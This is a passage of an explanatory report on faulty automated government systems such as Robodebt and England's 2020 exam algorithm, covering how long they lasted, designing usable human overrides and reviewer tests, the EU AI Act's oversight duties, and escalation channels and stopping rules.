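The average Robodebt was about $4,070. Giving up 431 debts of that size would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of the $1.763 billion total. A binding ruling against the department would have put the whole total at risk. Even if the department had been 99% sure of winning a test case, its expected loss from contesting it would have been 1% of the total, or about $17.6 million, compared with $4,070 for dropping the debt.

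An agency that considers only its own costs will settle even when it believes it is right, so a settlement doesn't prove that officials know their system is faulty. But settling does keep the system running, and each claimant has a good reason to accept because she gets everything she asked for. In a class action, the agency can no longer end the case by paying one person.

#### Leaving adverse rulings unpublished

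Each Robodebt claimant had to work out the legal argument from scratch, even though hundreds of others had already won. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy's conclusion that the government could have avoided much of the harm by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish first-tier benefit rulings that reach significant legal conclusions. It also wanted the departments to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention, so that the secretary of Social Services could not miss them. The Australian Government accepted all of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

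#### Making each person prove the error

In its Robodebt notices, the department asked people to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, and later extensions of the scheme covered more years. It had told them on its own website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

An agency can defend this by pointing out that the person knows best where she worked. That justifies asking her, but not treating her silence as proof. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, and staff had used them before Robodebt. Using them in hundreds of thousands of cases would have required the staff time that the scheme was supposed to save.

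#### Controlling the technical evidence

The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so people could not easily see that it had averaged their income. Those who found the mistake usually had help. Post Office branch managers were at a similar disadvantage because they could not see Horizon's error logs.

The department also paid the consultancy PwC to help improve the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report, so outsiders couldn't use it. The Royal Commission believed the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had stopped the report to keep it from the Ombudsman. However, PwC produced no document recording such an instruction, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared her of corrupt conduct.

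Grata Fund, which supports public-interest lawsuits, backed a freedom-of-information case seeking some of the scheme's early business plans, but the case failed at the tribunal. It is hard to justify hiding the formula for an ordinary debt, even though governments have legitimate reasons to keep some cabinet papers and fraud checks secret. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

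### An exam algorithm that lasted four days

England abandoned a grading algorithm much faster in 2020. After the pandemic forced ministers to cancel school exams, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its past results and its students' earlier attainment. The exam boards gave out those grades in order of rank.

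Suppose the model allows a class of 20 one top grade, because about one student in 20 has earned it there in the past. If the class has two outstanding students this year, only one can get the top grade, however good the other's work is. For very small classes, which were more common at private schools, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades instead.

Students received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Students protested in the streets, and on 17 August Ofqual and the government switched to the teachers' grades, except where the model's grade was higher.

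Several differences from Robodebt probably explain the speed:

- **Timing.** The algorithm affected a whole year group on the same morning. Robodebt's notices arrived privately over several years, so each recipient could believe that she was the only one with a problem.
- **Comparison.** Students could compare their result with a teacher's grade. Robodebt recipients had to reconstruct their earnings from old payslips.
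- **Allies.** Parents, schools and members of the governing party took the students' side. Robodebt's victims had welfare groups and some politicians behind them, but ministers could portray them as people who had taken taxpayers' money.
- **An alternative.** The teachers had already submitted their grades, so ministers could replace the algorithm overnight. Universities were also filling places that week, which made delay costly.

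Scotland had already reversed a similar decision a few days earlier, so English ministers also had an example to follow.

Robodebt dominated the news in January 2017, yet the government paused only part of it, so publicity alone can't explain why the algorithm was dropped. Dropping the algorithm cost the Treasury little at first, whereas ending Robodebt would have left a budget shortfall.

The students' victory also brought the grade inflation that Ofqual had built its model to prevent. The share of A-level entries awarded one of the two top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for. A fast withdrawal shows that the people affected had power, but it doesn't prove that the replacement was more accurate.

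### How long systems lasted after the first warning

This table compares Robodebt and the exam algorithm with five systems from earlier sections. The count starts from the first internal warning with a reasonably clear date, so there may have been earlier warnings.

| System | First documented internal warning | Stopped | Time between | What forced the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014: legal advice against averaging | November 2019 | 5 years | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's opinion |
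| Phoenix | June 2015: executives cancelled the pilot because of defects | Still running in December 2026 | More than 11 years so far | Nothing yet; its replacement is due to start in 2027 |
| MiDAS | By mid-2014: records of a data fault | August 2015, for fraud findings without human oversight | More than 1 year | Unclear; a 2017 lawsuit settlement made the change binding |
| Horizon | By 1999: Fujitsu employees knew of false losses | 2019, when a court rejected the Post Office's claims about its data | About 20 years | A lawsuit by about 555 claimants |
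| CAAPI | March 2021: an adviser told his supervisor | July 2021 | 4 months | Apparently the adviser's own analysis |
| Dutch benefits affair | March 2017: Sandra Palmen's memo | 2019 | About 2 years | Pressure from parliament and the press |
| England's exam algorithm | No clear date; students received grades on 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days after the results | Protests, with teachers' grades available as a replacement |

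The sources disagree about when Robodebt ended. The Royal Commission and both judges say November 2019, but the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says 2020, which may refer to the decision to refund and cancel old debts. The start of the gap is also uncertain, because LSJ reports that there is no evidence that Human Services received the November 2014 advice at the time. Counting from the February 2015 briefing, which did mention the need for legislation, would shorten the gap by about three months.

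The end date for Horizon depends on what counts as stopping. The Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions in 2013, about 14 years after the first warning, but branches still use a later version of the software. In the Dutch affair, the National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings since 2010, which would make the gap between warning and stopping about nine years. The accusations began long before the tax office introduced its risk model.

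CAAPI is the only system in the table that an organisation seems to have withdrawn mainly because of its own staff's evidence. It was also among the easiest to give up, since employees could enter the claims by hand and nobody had to repay anything. This suggests that internal evidence is most likely to stop a faulty system when the system is easy to give up, though a table of well-known failures can't show how long a typical faulty system lasts.

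### What remains after withdrawal

Turning off a system doesn't remove its results from people's lives or from other organisations' files. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes the term "AI debris" for what persists, and divides it into six types:

- **Equity debris** is lasting harm to people the system treated unfairly, such as debts or lost homes.
- **Data debris** consists of wrong scores and labels that stay in databases.
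- **Procedural debris** is a way of working built around the system, such as a checklist that still uses its risk categories.
- **Capability debris** is the loss of staff who know how to do the work without it.
- **Legitimacy debris** is lost trust, which can make people suspicious of a better system later.
- **Accountability debris** is unsettled responsibility for what went wrong.

The paper is mainly theoretical, and one of its two cases supports it better than the other. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong suggests that the tool may have influenced recruiters' later habits but acknowledges there is no public evidence of this. The Dutch case is much better documented. More than 1,600 children of affected families were taken from their homes, and in 2021 fewer than half of recognised victims had received compensation.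 Those harms show that withdrawing a system isn't enough, though the risk model was only one part of the affair.

Copied data can also carry an old system's mistakes into a new one. Suppose the made-up benefits agency from the first section switches off its fraud detector but keeps the 135 flags in its files, about 70% of which are on honest people. If the agency trains a new model on those flags, the model will learn to treat similar people as fraudulent, and its developers may mistake its agreement with the old records for accuracy.

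Correcting the agency's own database would not be enough if it had already sent the flags elsewhere. Australia's government passed Robodebts to private debt collectors and took money from people's tax refunds. An agency in that position needs a record of every decision the system made and every organisation that received it. Frimpong recommends freezing such a record when a system closes, but an agency that never logged where it sent the data will have to reconstruct the list of recipients from whatever records its partners kept.

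## How to build an override that people can use

A faulty system has usually harmed many people by the time a court or a protest stops it. A reviewer who overrides a wrong output can prevent the harm from that output, but only if her employer has made overriding practical. Much of the research on this uses prediction tools or language models, so it applies fairly directly to AI.

### What a reviewer needs

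The reviewer needs authority to depart from the system's output, information independent of that output, enough time to use that information, and no penalty for reasonable disagreement. An organisation can test each of these separately.

| Requirement | What it means in practice | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can change the decision herself, or quickly reach someone who can | Follow a sample of recorded disagreements and count how many changed the decision, and how long that took |
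| Independent information | She can see evidence that the system did not produce or rely on | Give an expert some past errors, the reviewer's screen and unlimited time, and count how many errors the expert finds |
| Time | She can read that evidence at a normal workload | Compare the errors that reviewers catch at their usual pace with those they catch without a deadline |
| No penalty | A disagreement that was reasonable on the facts she had does not hurt her pay or career, even if it proves wrong | Compare the appraisals of staff who override often with those of staff who rarely do, and look for targets that punish overrides |

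Employers often meet some of these requirements and not others. HMRC's staff had the authority to decide whether to suspend child benefit, but they no longer had the employment check. Case managers at naviHealth could read their patients' notes, but former employees said a length-of-stay target discouraged case managers from acting on them. If each requirement were met in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be met in only 41% (0.8⁴).

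Reviewers need independent information that could contradict a fraud flag, such as a payslip or a phone call to the claimant. A screen that lists the reasons for the flag may not provide this, because the reasons will agree with one another if they all come from the same wrong wage record.

An employer can protect staff from penalties and still hold them accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the flight experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An employer can therefore ask staff to explain their decisions, as long as it asks those who followed the output as often as those who overrode it. If both choices require the same paperwork, an employee is also less likely to follow an output she doubts just to save effort.

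### Green's case against human oversight policies

Overrides appeal to policymakers because they seem to make almost any system acceptable. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks such policies can do more harm than good. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 of them. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some stress that staff can use their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. The argument against them runs as follows:

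1. People can't do the job that these policies give them. They often follow wrong outputs, and when they override, they often choose the wrong cases. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed this.
2. Officials still treat the reviewer as a protection, so they adopt tools that they would otherwise consider too unreliable or too controversial.
3. When a tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer for not catching the error.
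4. Calls for better overrides can mislead, because they direct attention to the reviewer's conduct and away from whether the agency should have used the tool at all.

An agency can then promote the tool as better than its staff's judgement and still answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision, and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, before adopting one. The agency could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval.

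Later research gives the first step some support. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI. The Allegheny screeners also used original records and their own experience to correct many scores that were too low. Whether people can oversee an algorithm therefore depends on conditions that an agency can test.

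The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to judge. HMRC's scheme fits it well, since HMRC said the decisions were not automated because its staff had a role in them. But MiDAS ran for close to two years without active human oversight, so some agencies will use a bad system even when they can't cite a human reviewer to justify it.

Green's alternative has a weakness, because democratic approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. An Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt after reading a proposal that misdescribed it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests a related check in which courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, so auditing should cost less than reviewing every case. But a tool with a 2% error rate might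 pass its audit, and the people affected by its errors would still need someone with the power to correct their cases.

Green's objection is strong against an override that nobody has tested, so an agency should test its reviewers before launching the system. If they miss most errors, the agency should evaluate the system as if nobody were checking it, and decide on that basis whether to use it.

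### Why the override rate proves little

An agency that wants to show that its reviewers are doing their job may publish its override rate, the share of outputs that they set aside. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Then

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts justified overrides and the second counts mistaken ones. Two very different agencies can have the same total.

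| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 90% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 50% | 7% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly overridden (f) | 2% | 5% |
| **Override rate** | **6.8%** | **6.8%** |
| Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | 50 | 63 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | 50 | 837 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden per 1,000 | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 | 68 | 842 |

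Agency B may look far-fetched, but Michigan reversed 93% of the findings that MiDAS had made alone.

Checking whether the overrides were justified makes the comparison even more misleading. In Agency A, 50 of the 68 overrides (74%) were justified. In Agency B, 63 of the 68 (93%) were, because almost any output its reviewers override will be wrong.

A fall in the override rate is also ambiguous. In the staffing example, the system looked better because reviewers were rushed. Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because staff could meet it by overriding at random.

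The override rate becomes more useful once the agency has estimated e from a random sample. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than they made overrides, so d is at most the override rate divided by e. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 0.5% of all outputs, they catch at most 10% of the errors.

The same formula shows when review does more harm than good. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, review helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, which means

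e > f / (d + f)

For Agency A's reviewers, the right-hand side is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%. If a new version of the system cuts the error rate to 2% and the reviewers behave as before, they will remove 10 errors from every 1,000 decisions and add about 20. But if a missed error does nine times as much harm as a mistaken override, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, and the review is still worth having.

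### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that testers place among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. The testers know the right answer in advance, so they can measure d directly.

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors, or 40%. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60, which is 6.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 12 points, so the true rate is probably between 28% and 52%. This estimate is imprecise but good enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch 80% of errors.

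Getting the same precision from ordinary cases would take much longer. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the agency would have to investigate about 1,200 of them to find 60 errors. At 15 minutes each, that takes 300 hours. Reviewing 60 seeded cases takes 15 hours, plus the time to prepare them. The agency still needs a random sample to estimate e, because seeded errors don't show how often the system is wrong.

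Airports have used this method for years. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and then shows the screener that the weapon was a test.

The result depends on which errors the testers choose. Absurd errors will make reviewers look better than they are. Errors from successful appeals are realistic, but they leave out people who never appealed, so testers should add errors found in random samples. The test should also include cases that the system wrongly passed. With 15 errors of each of four kinds, the margin of error for each kind would be about 25 percentage points, so the test would reveal only a very large weakness in how reviewers handle any one kind.

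Seeding can also help show which requirement is missing. Testers could give half of the reviewers more time, or an extra record, and compare the results. They could also ask reviewers to note their doubts in a file that managers can't see. If reviewers doubt 36 of the 60 errors but override only 24, they have let 12 through despite their doubts, perhaps because they lack authority or fear a penalty. The 24 errors that no one doubted point to a shortage of time or information.

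#### Costs and ethics in live work

In live work, a seeded error that a reviewer misses can do harm. If reviewers catch 24 of 60 false fraud flags, the other 36 will become accusations unless someone intervenes. Testers should use fictional claimants, or closed cases with the identifying details changed, and block any resulting letters or payment changes. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the seeded cases and afterwards remove them from the agency's statistics and any data it might use to train another model.

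Hospitals should be more cautious, because a fake sepsis alert for a real patient would take a nurse away from other patients and might lead to unnecessary treatment. Simulations and old records are safer, although staff may be more careful when they know they are taking a test.

Seeding also involves deceiving employees. An agency can reduce this problem by consulting staff representatives first and telling reviewers that it seeds errors, but not in which cases. It should not use the results to rank reviewers. If 12 reviewers share the 60 errors, each gets five, and the margin of error for one reviewer is about 43 points. A ranking would mostly reflect luck, and reviewers who feared it might override anything odd, which would raise f.

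The test can also change what it measures, because people are better at finding things that turn up often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for an object in cluttered images. They missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the images, but 30% of the time when it was in only 1%. Seeding makes errors more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them during the test. An agency that seeds errors all year keeps this benefit, but one that tests once a year should assume that its result overstates the share reviewers normally catch.

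### Changing what reviewers see

Designers have tried to make reviewers more critical by changing the display. The results are mixed, and most of the experiments were short and used low-stakes tasks.

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Green considered this one of the more promising ideas. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to make decisions about nutrition with help from an AI. Designs that forced people to think, including one in which they decided first, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. People rated the most effective designs worst, so a satisfaction survey could lead an agency to drop them.

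*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found a drawback to deciding first. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Deciding first can therefore raise d and f together. It also requires reviewers to do the whole job themselves, which is impossible if the agency has cut their time to a couple of minutes per case.

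**Showing uncertainty.** In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a language model. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still relied too much on some of its wrong answers. This measure depends on the model expressing doubt where it is likely to be wrong. If it states its worst mistakes with confidence, the display will steer reviewers away from checking them.

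Simply adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation has often failed to help people catch its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Explanations are more useful when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze. In a benefits office, a link to the payslip line behind a figure is likely to help more than a paragraph about why the figure is suspicious.

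**Training and warnings** have the weakest record. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice throughout. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but wrong advice still lowered the physicians' scores.

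In Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, training about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce. In a benefits office, such training might help reviewers question false fraud flags without helping them find fraud that the system missed.

These results may not hold for an agency's own staff. The agency can test two versions of a screen on the same seeded errors and keep the one that raises d without raising f too much.

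### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these requirements law for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

#### The provider's duties

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

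Providers must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires only awareness and places that duty on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They add that the duty would be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an output often requires knowing what the right decision was. They suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI. The training experiments support their concern, since people can know about automation bias and still show it.

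A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

#### The deployer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Deployers must also monitor the system and, in most cases, keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

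If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It does not have to wait for proof of harm. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

Authority is the only one of the four requirements for a usable override that the Act states clearly. Neither article mentions time, independent information or protection from penalties, although "support" could include enough time. The articles also don't explicitly require a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

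The European Data Protection Supervisor sets a higher standard in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which is guidance and not a legal interpretation. It considers oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, and warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful decisions. Its practical measures include sampling, audits and enough time for review. Seeded errors would be one way to test whether a deployer meets that standard.

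The European Commission has also moved to close a loophole in rules that cover only fully automated decisions, which an agency can avoid by adding a reviewer who approves everything. In draft guidelines from 2026, the Commission said that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it.

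#### When the duties apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
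| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

An older system is one that was on the market or in use before the relevant start date. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

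The delay is easier to defend for companies that can't comply without technical standards than for agencies that could start testing their reviewers now. The exemption for older systems also gives organizations a reason to launch early. A benefits agency that introduces a system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires a working override, and a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely.

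## How to build escalation channels and stopping rules

A reviewer with a usable override can protect the people whose files she checks, but she can't repair the system. Good reviewers can even delay a repair, because when they catch an error, nobody complains or appeals, and the system's owner sees less evidence of a fault. The Allegheny screeners corrected many faulty scores without discovering the glitch that caused them.

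An escalation channel takes a concern about the whole system to someone with the power to stop it. The organisation must decide who may report, who receives the report, what evidence is enough, when an answer is due, who may suspend the system, and how the work will get done during a suspension. It also needs a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which it must suspend the system even if nobody has reported a fault. Much of the experience with these arrangements comes from aviation, car factories, space flight and hospitals, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

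### Who may report, and to whom

Everyone who sees the system's outputs or is affected by them, including contractors, temporary staff and claimants, should be able to report a fault. Reports should go to an office outside the chain of command that runs the system.

US aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

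The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing any report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or accident. NASA has received roughly two million reports.

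The neutral recipient and the limited immunity would transfer well to AI. A reviewer who realises that she has approved dozens of wrong outputs has a strong reason to keep quiet, and hers is the report the agency most needs. But an agency should expect caseworkers to be less willing to report than pilots, because a false fraud flag doesn't endanger a caseworker the way a crash endangers a pilot. NASA also can't ground an aircraft and can only pass on what it learns, so an agency that copied only the reporting system would have an office that learned of problems but had no power to stop the AI system.

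#### Protecting the person who reports

Removing a person's name doesn't keep her anonymous if her evidence identifies her. Only a few people at an agency could analyse hundreds of thousands of claims, so a manager who reads the analysis can guess who wrote it.

The law can help such people, but slowly. The VA removed Oguntade in 2021 after he warned about CAAPI, and by September 2026 he had won only the right to a hearing. An organisation can offer faster protection by requiring managers to get the reporting office's approval before they dismiss a reporter, decline to renew their contract or give them a poor rating. The rule could last, say, two years, and should cover people on fixed-term contracts, whom a manager can otherwise remove by letting the contract run out. Some weak performers might file reports to protect their jobs, so the office must be free to approve a dismissal that has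 nothing to do with the report.

Outside investigators need protection from false answers too. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Robodebt inquiry, Australian ministers promised to strengthen whistleblower protection in two stages and to give officials statutory duties when they respond to the Ombudsman. These duties directly address a failure in 2017, when officials misled the Ombudsman's investigators. Ministers also agreed with the Royal Commission that such reforms would not be enough without the will of the government of the day.

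### What evidence is enough, and how soon an answer is due

Starting an inquiry should take much weaker evidence than stopping a system. Martha's Rule, an extreme example from English hospitals, lets patients, families and staff call for an urgent review by a different clinical team without any proof. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after doctors failed to act on her parents' concerns. By September 2025 the health service was extending the scheme to all 210 acute inpatient sites in England, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025).

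NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. About a third of the calls (4,336) concerned acute deterioration. Of those, 574 led to a move to intensive or specialist care or a similar escalation, and 1,930 led to other changes in treatment. Together, these two groups make up about 19% of all calls.

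Staff also made 1,781 calls to the helplines up to February 2026, and 61% of these helped to identify acute deterioration, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). Evidently some hospital employees also need a way to raise concerns outside their own team.

These figures show that a useful share of calls can identify real problems even when callers need almost no evidence. We can't tell from them how many patients would have died without the calls, because there is no comparison group and some teams would have noticed the problem anyway. The low threshold and the second team transfer to AI. But each call concerns one patient, so Martha's Rule is closer to overriding one decision than to stopping a system. A benefits agency that copied it would still have to count the calls about each system and look for patterns.

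To find out whether a reported error is part of a pattern, the office that receives the report could check 20 similar cases chosen at random. Four or more errors would turn up less than 1% of the time if the system were wrong in only 4% of such cases, but 77% of the time if it were wrong in 25% of them. At 15 minutes a case, the check takes five hours, and the reporter doesn't have to explain what is causing the errors.

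The deadline for answering a report should depend on how fast the harm builds up. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and 10% of them are wrong, it makes about 50 errors each working day, or about 500 in ten working days. The channel could require a written answer within ten working days, signed by a named person. If none arrives, the report should pass automatically to someone who can suspend the system, so that a manager can't block it by not replying.

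### Who may suspend the system

In Toyota's factories, an assembly worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station, usually within about a minute. According to a much-quoted press comparison from 2007, workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. If those figures are roughly right, installing a cord does very little unless workers also believe that pulling it will bring them help and not trouble.

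Stopping a car line is easier than stopping most automated decisions because the fault is usually visible, the line restarts in minutes, and the half-built car can wait. A wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal, and the claimant may not be able to wait. The graded response is easier to apply to automated decisions. A caseworker could be allowed to hold one type of case for a day while a specialist looks at it, without being able to switch off the whole system.

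The better model for the whole system is the independent technical authority that investigators proposed after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return. The investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. The proposed authority would control technical requirements and every waiver of them, be funded directly by NASA headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

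NASA set up a version of this authority, and all 22 remaining shuttle flights returned safely. That is weak evidence that the authority worked, because two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the next 22 had about a 68% chance of all returning safely anyway. A stronger argument for the proposal is that it addresses the problem in the Phoenix launch, where the executives who judged readiness also answered for the budget and the launch date. A small agency can't afford its own authority, but several could share one.

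The authority should be able to suspend a system before anyone has proved the cause of the fault. The owner could appeal, but the system would stay off in the meantime. To discourage needless stops, each suspension could expire after, say, 20 working days unless the authority renews it and gives reasons.

#### A new person for the decision to continue

Someone who did not start the project should decide whether to resume it, because a newcomer can stop it without admitting to a mistake. This is true whether the original owner is biased or only protecting himself. The studies of bank managers and other research on escalation give this recommendation only modest support. A newcomer also knows less about the system, and she may cancel a sound project because its failure would count against her while its success would be credited to her predecessor. Giving her the audit results and a stopping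 rule written before she arrived would reduce both problems.

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to suspend high-risk systems in some circumstances, but it leaves them to choose who decides.

### What runs in the system's place

A channel that makes it easy to stop a system will sometimes do harm, because the alternative can be worse. Suppose the system is wrong in 8% of cases and the manual process it replaced was wrong in 12%. If an agency with 10,000 cases a month went back to manual work for two months, it would make 2,400 wrong decisions instead of 1,600, and claimants would wait longer. In a hospital, turning off a mediocre sepsis alert could lead to deaths if nurses have come to rely on it.

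This is a serious objection, and the best answer is to measure the manual process before replacing it. Otherwise, managers who want to keep the system can assert that people would do worse. Agencies can also usually stop part of a system without stopping all of it. If a fraud detector is making too many errors, an agency can suspend the accusations and keep paying claims, which costs money but takes nobody's income away. In Medicare's WISeR trial, Innovaccer similarly approved every request while its software was unfinished. A partial stop is less useful where an error in either direction can kill, as with sepsis alerts.

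The manual process may also be worse only because the mandate dismantled it. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 cases a month take 2,500 hours, or about 18 people working 140 hours each. An agency could keep one person deciding a random 5% of cases by hand. She couldn't replace the system, but her work would preserve the skill and give the agency a current error rate for manual decisions. The fallback plan would then have to specify which cases staff would take first, and whether everyone else would wait or receive provisional payments.

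Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose considering the fallback before automating a job. Their protocol, developed at the bank Santander's AI lab, gives each role a set of risk scores between 0 and 1. The resilience risk score reflects whether people could take over and how long the organisation could tolerate an outage. Under the protocol, a role that scores 0.70 or more on this measure should stay with people. Another score takes into account the cost of bringing back human oversight.

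Asking these questions early is sensible, but averaging the scores can hide a serious weakness. In one example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61, so it passes. A later check on regulatory risk puts a similar role under human supervision, but that supervision can't last without staff who know the work. For a critical function, having no fallback should block automation, however good the other scores are. The protocol is also largely untested, since Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by internal consensus and applied them only to simplified roles.

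### A stopping rule, worked through

Suppose an agency decides to tolerate an error rate of 4%. Each month auditors check 200 randomly chosen decisions, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The agency must suspend the system if the auditors find 15 or more errors.

Four per cent of 200 is only eight, so 15 may look too lenient. But the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. If the agency suspended at nine errors, it would stop a system running at exactly 4% in about 41% of months. The chance of reaching 15 errors when the true error rate is e comes from the binomial distribution:

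P(15 or more) = the sum, for k from 15 to 200, of C(200, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 200.

| True error rate | Stopped in any one month | Stopped within 3 months | Stopped within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5% | 5% | 17% |
| 6% | 22% | 53% | 95% |
| 8% | 64% | 95% | More than 99% |
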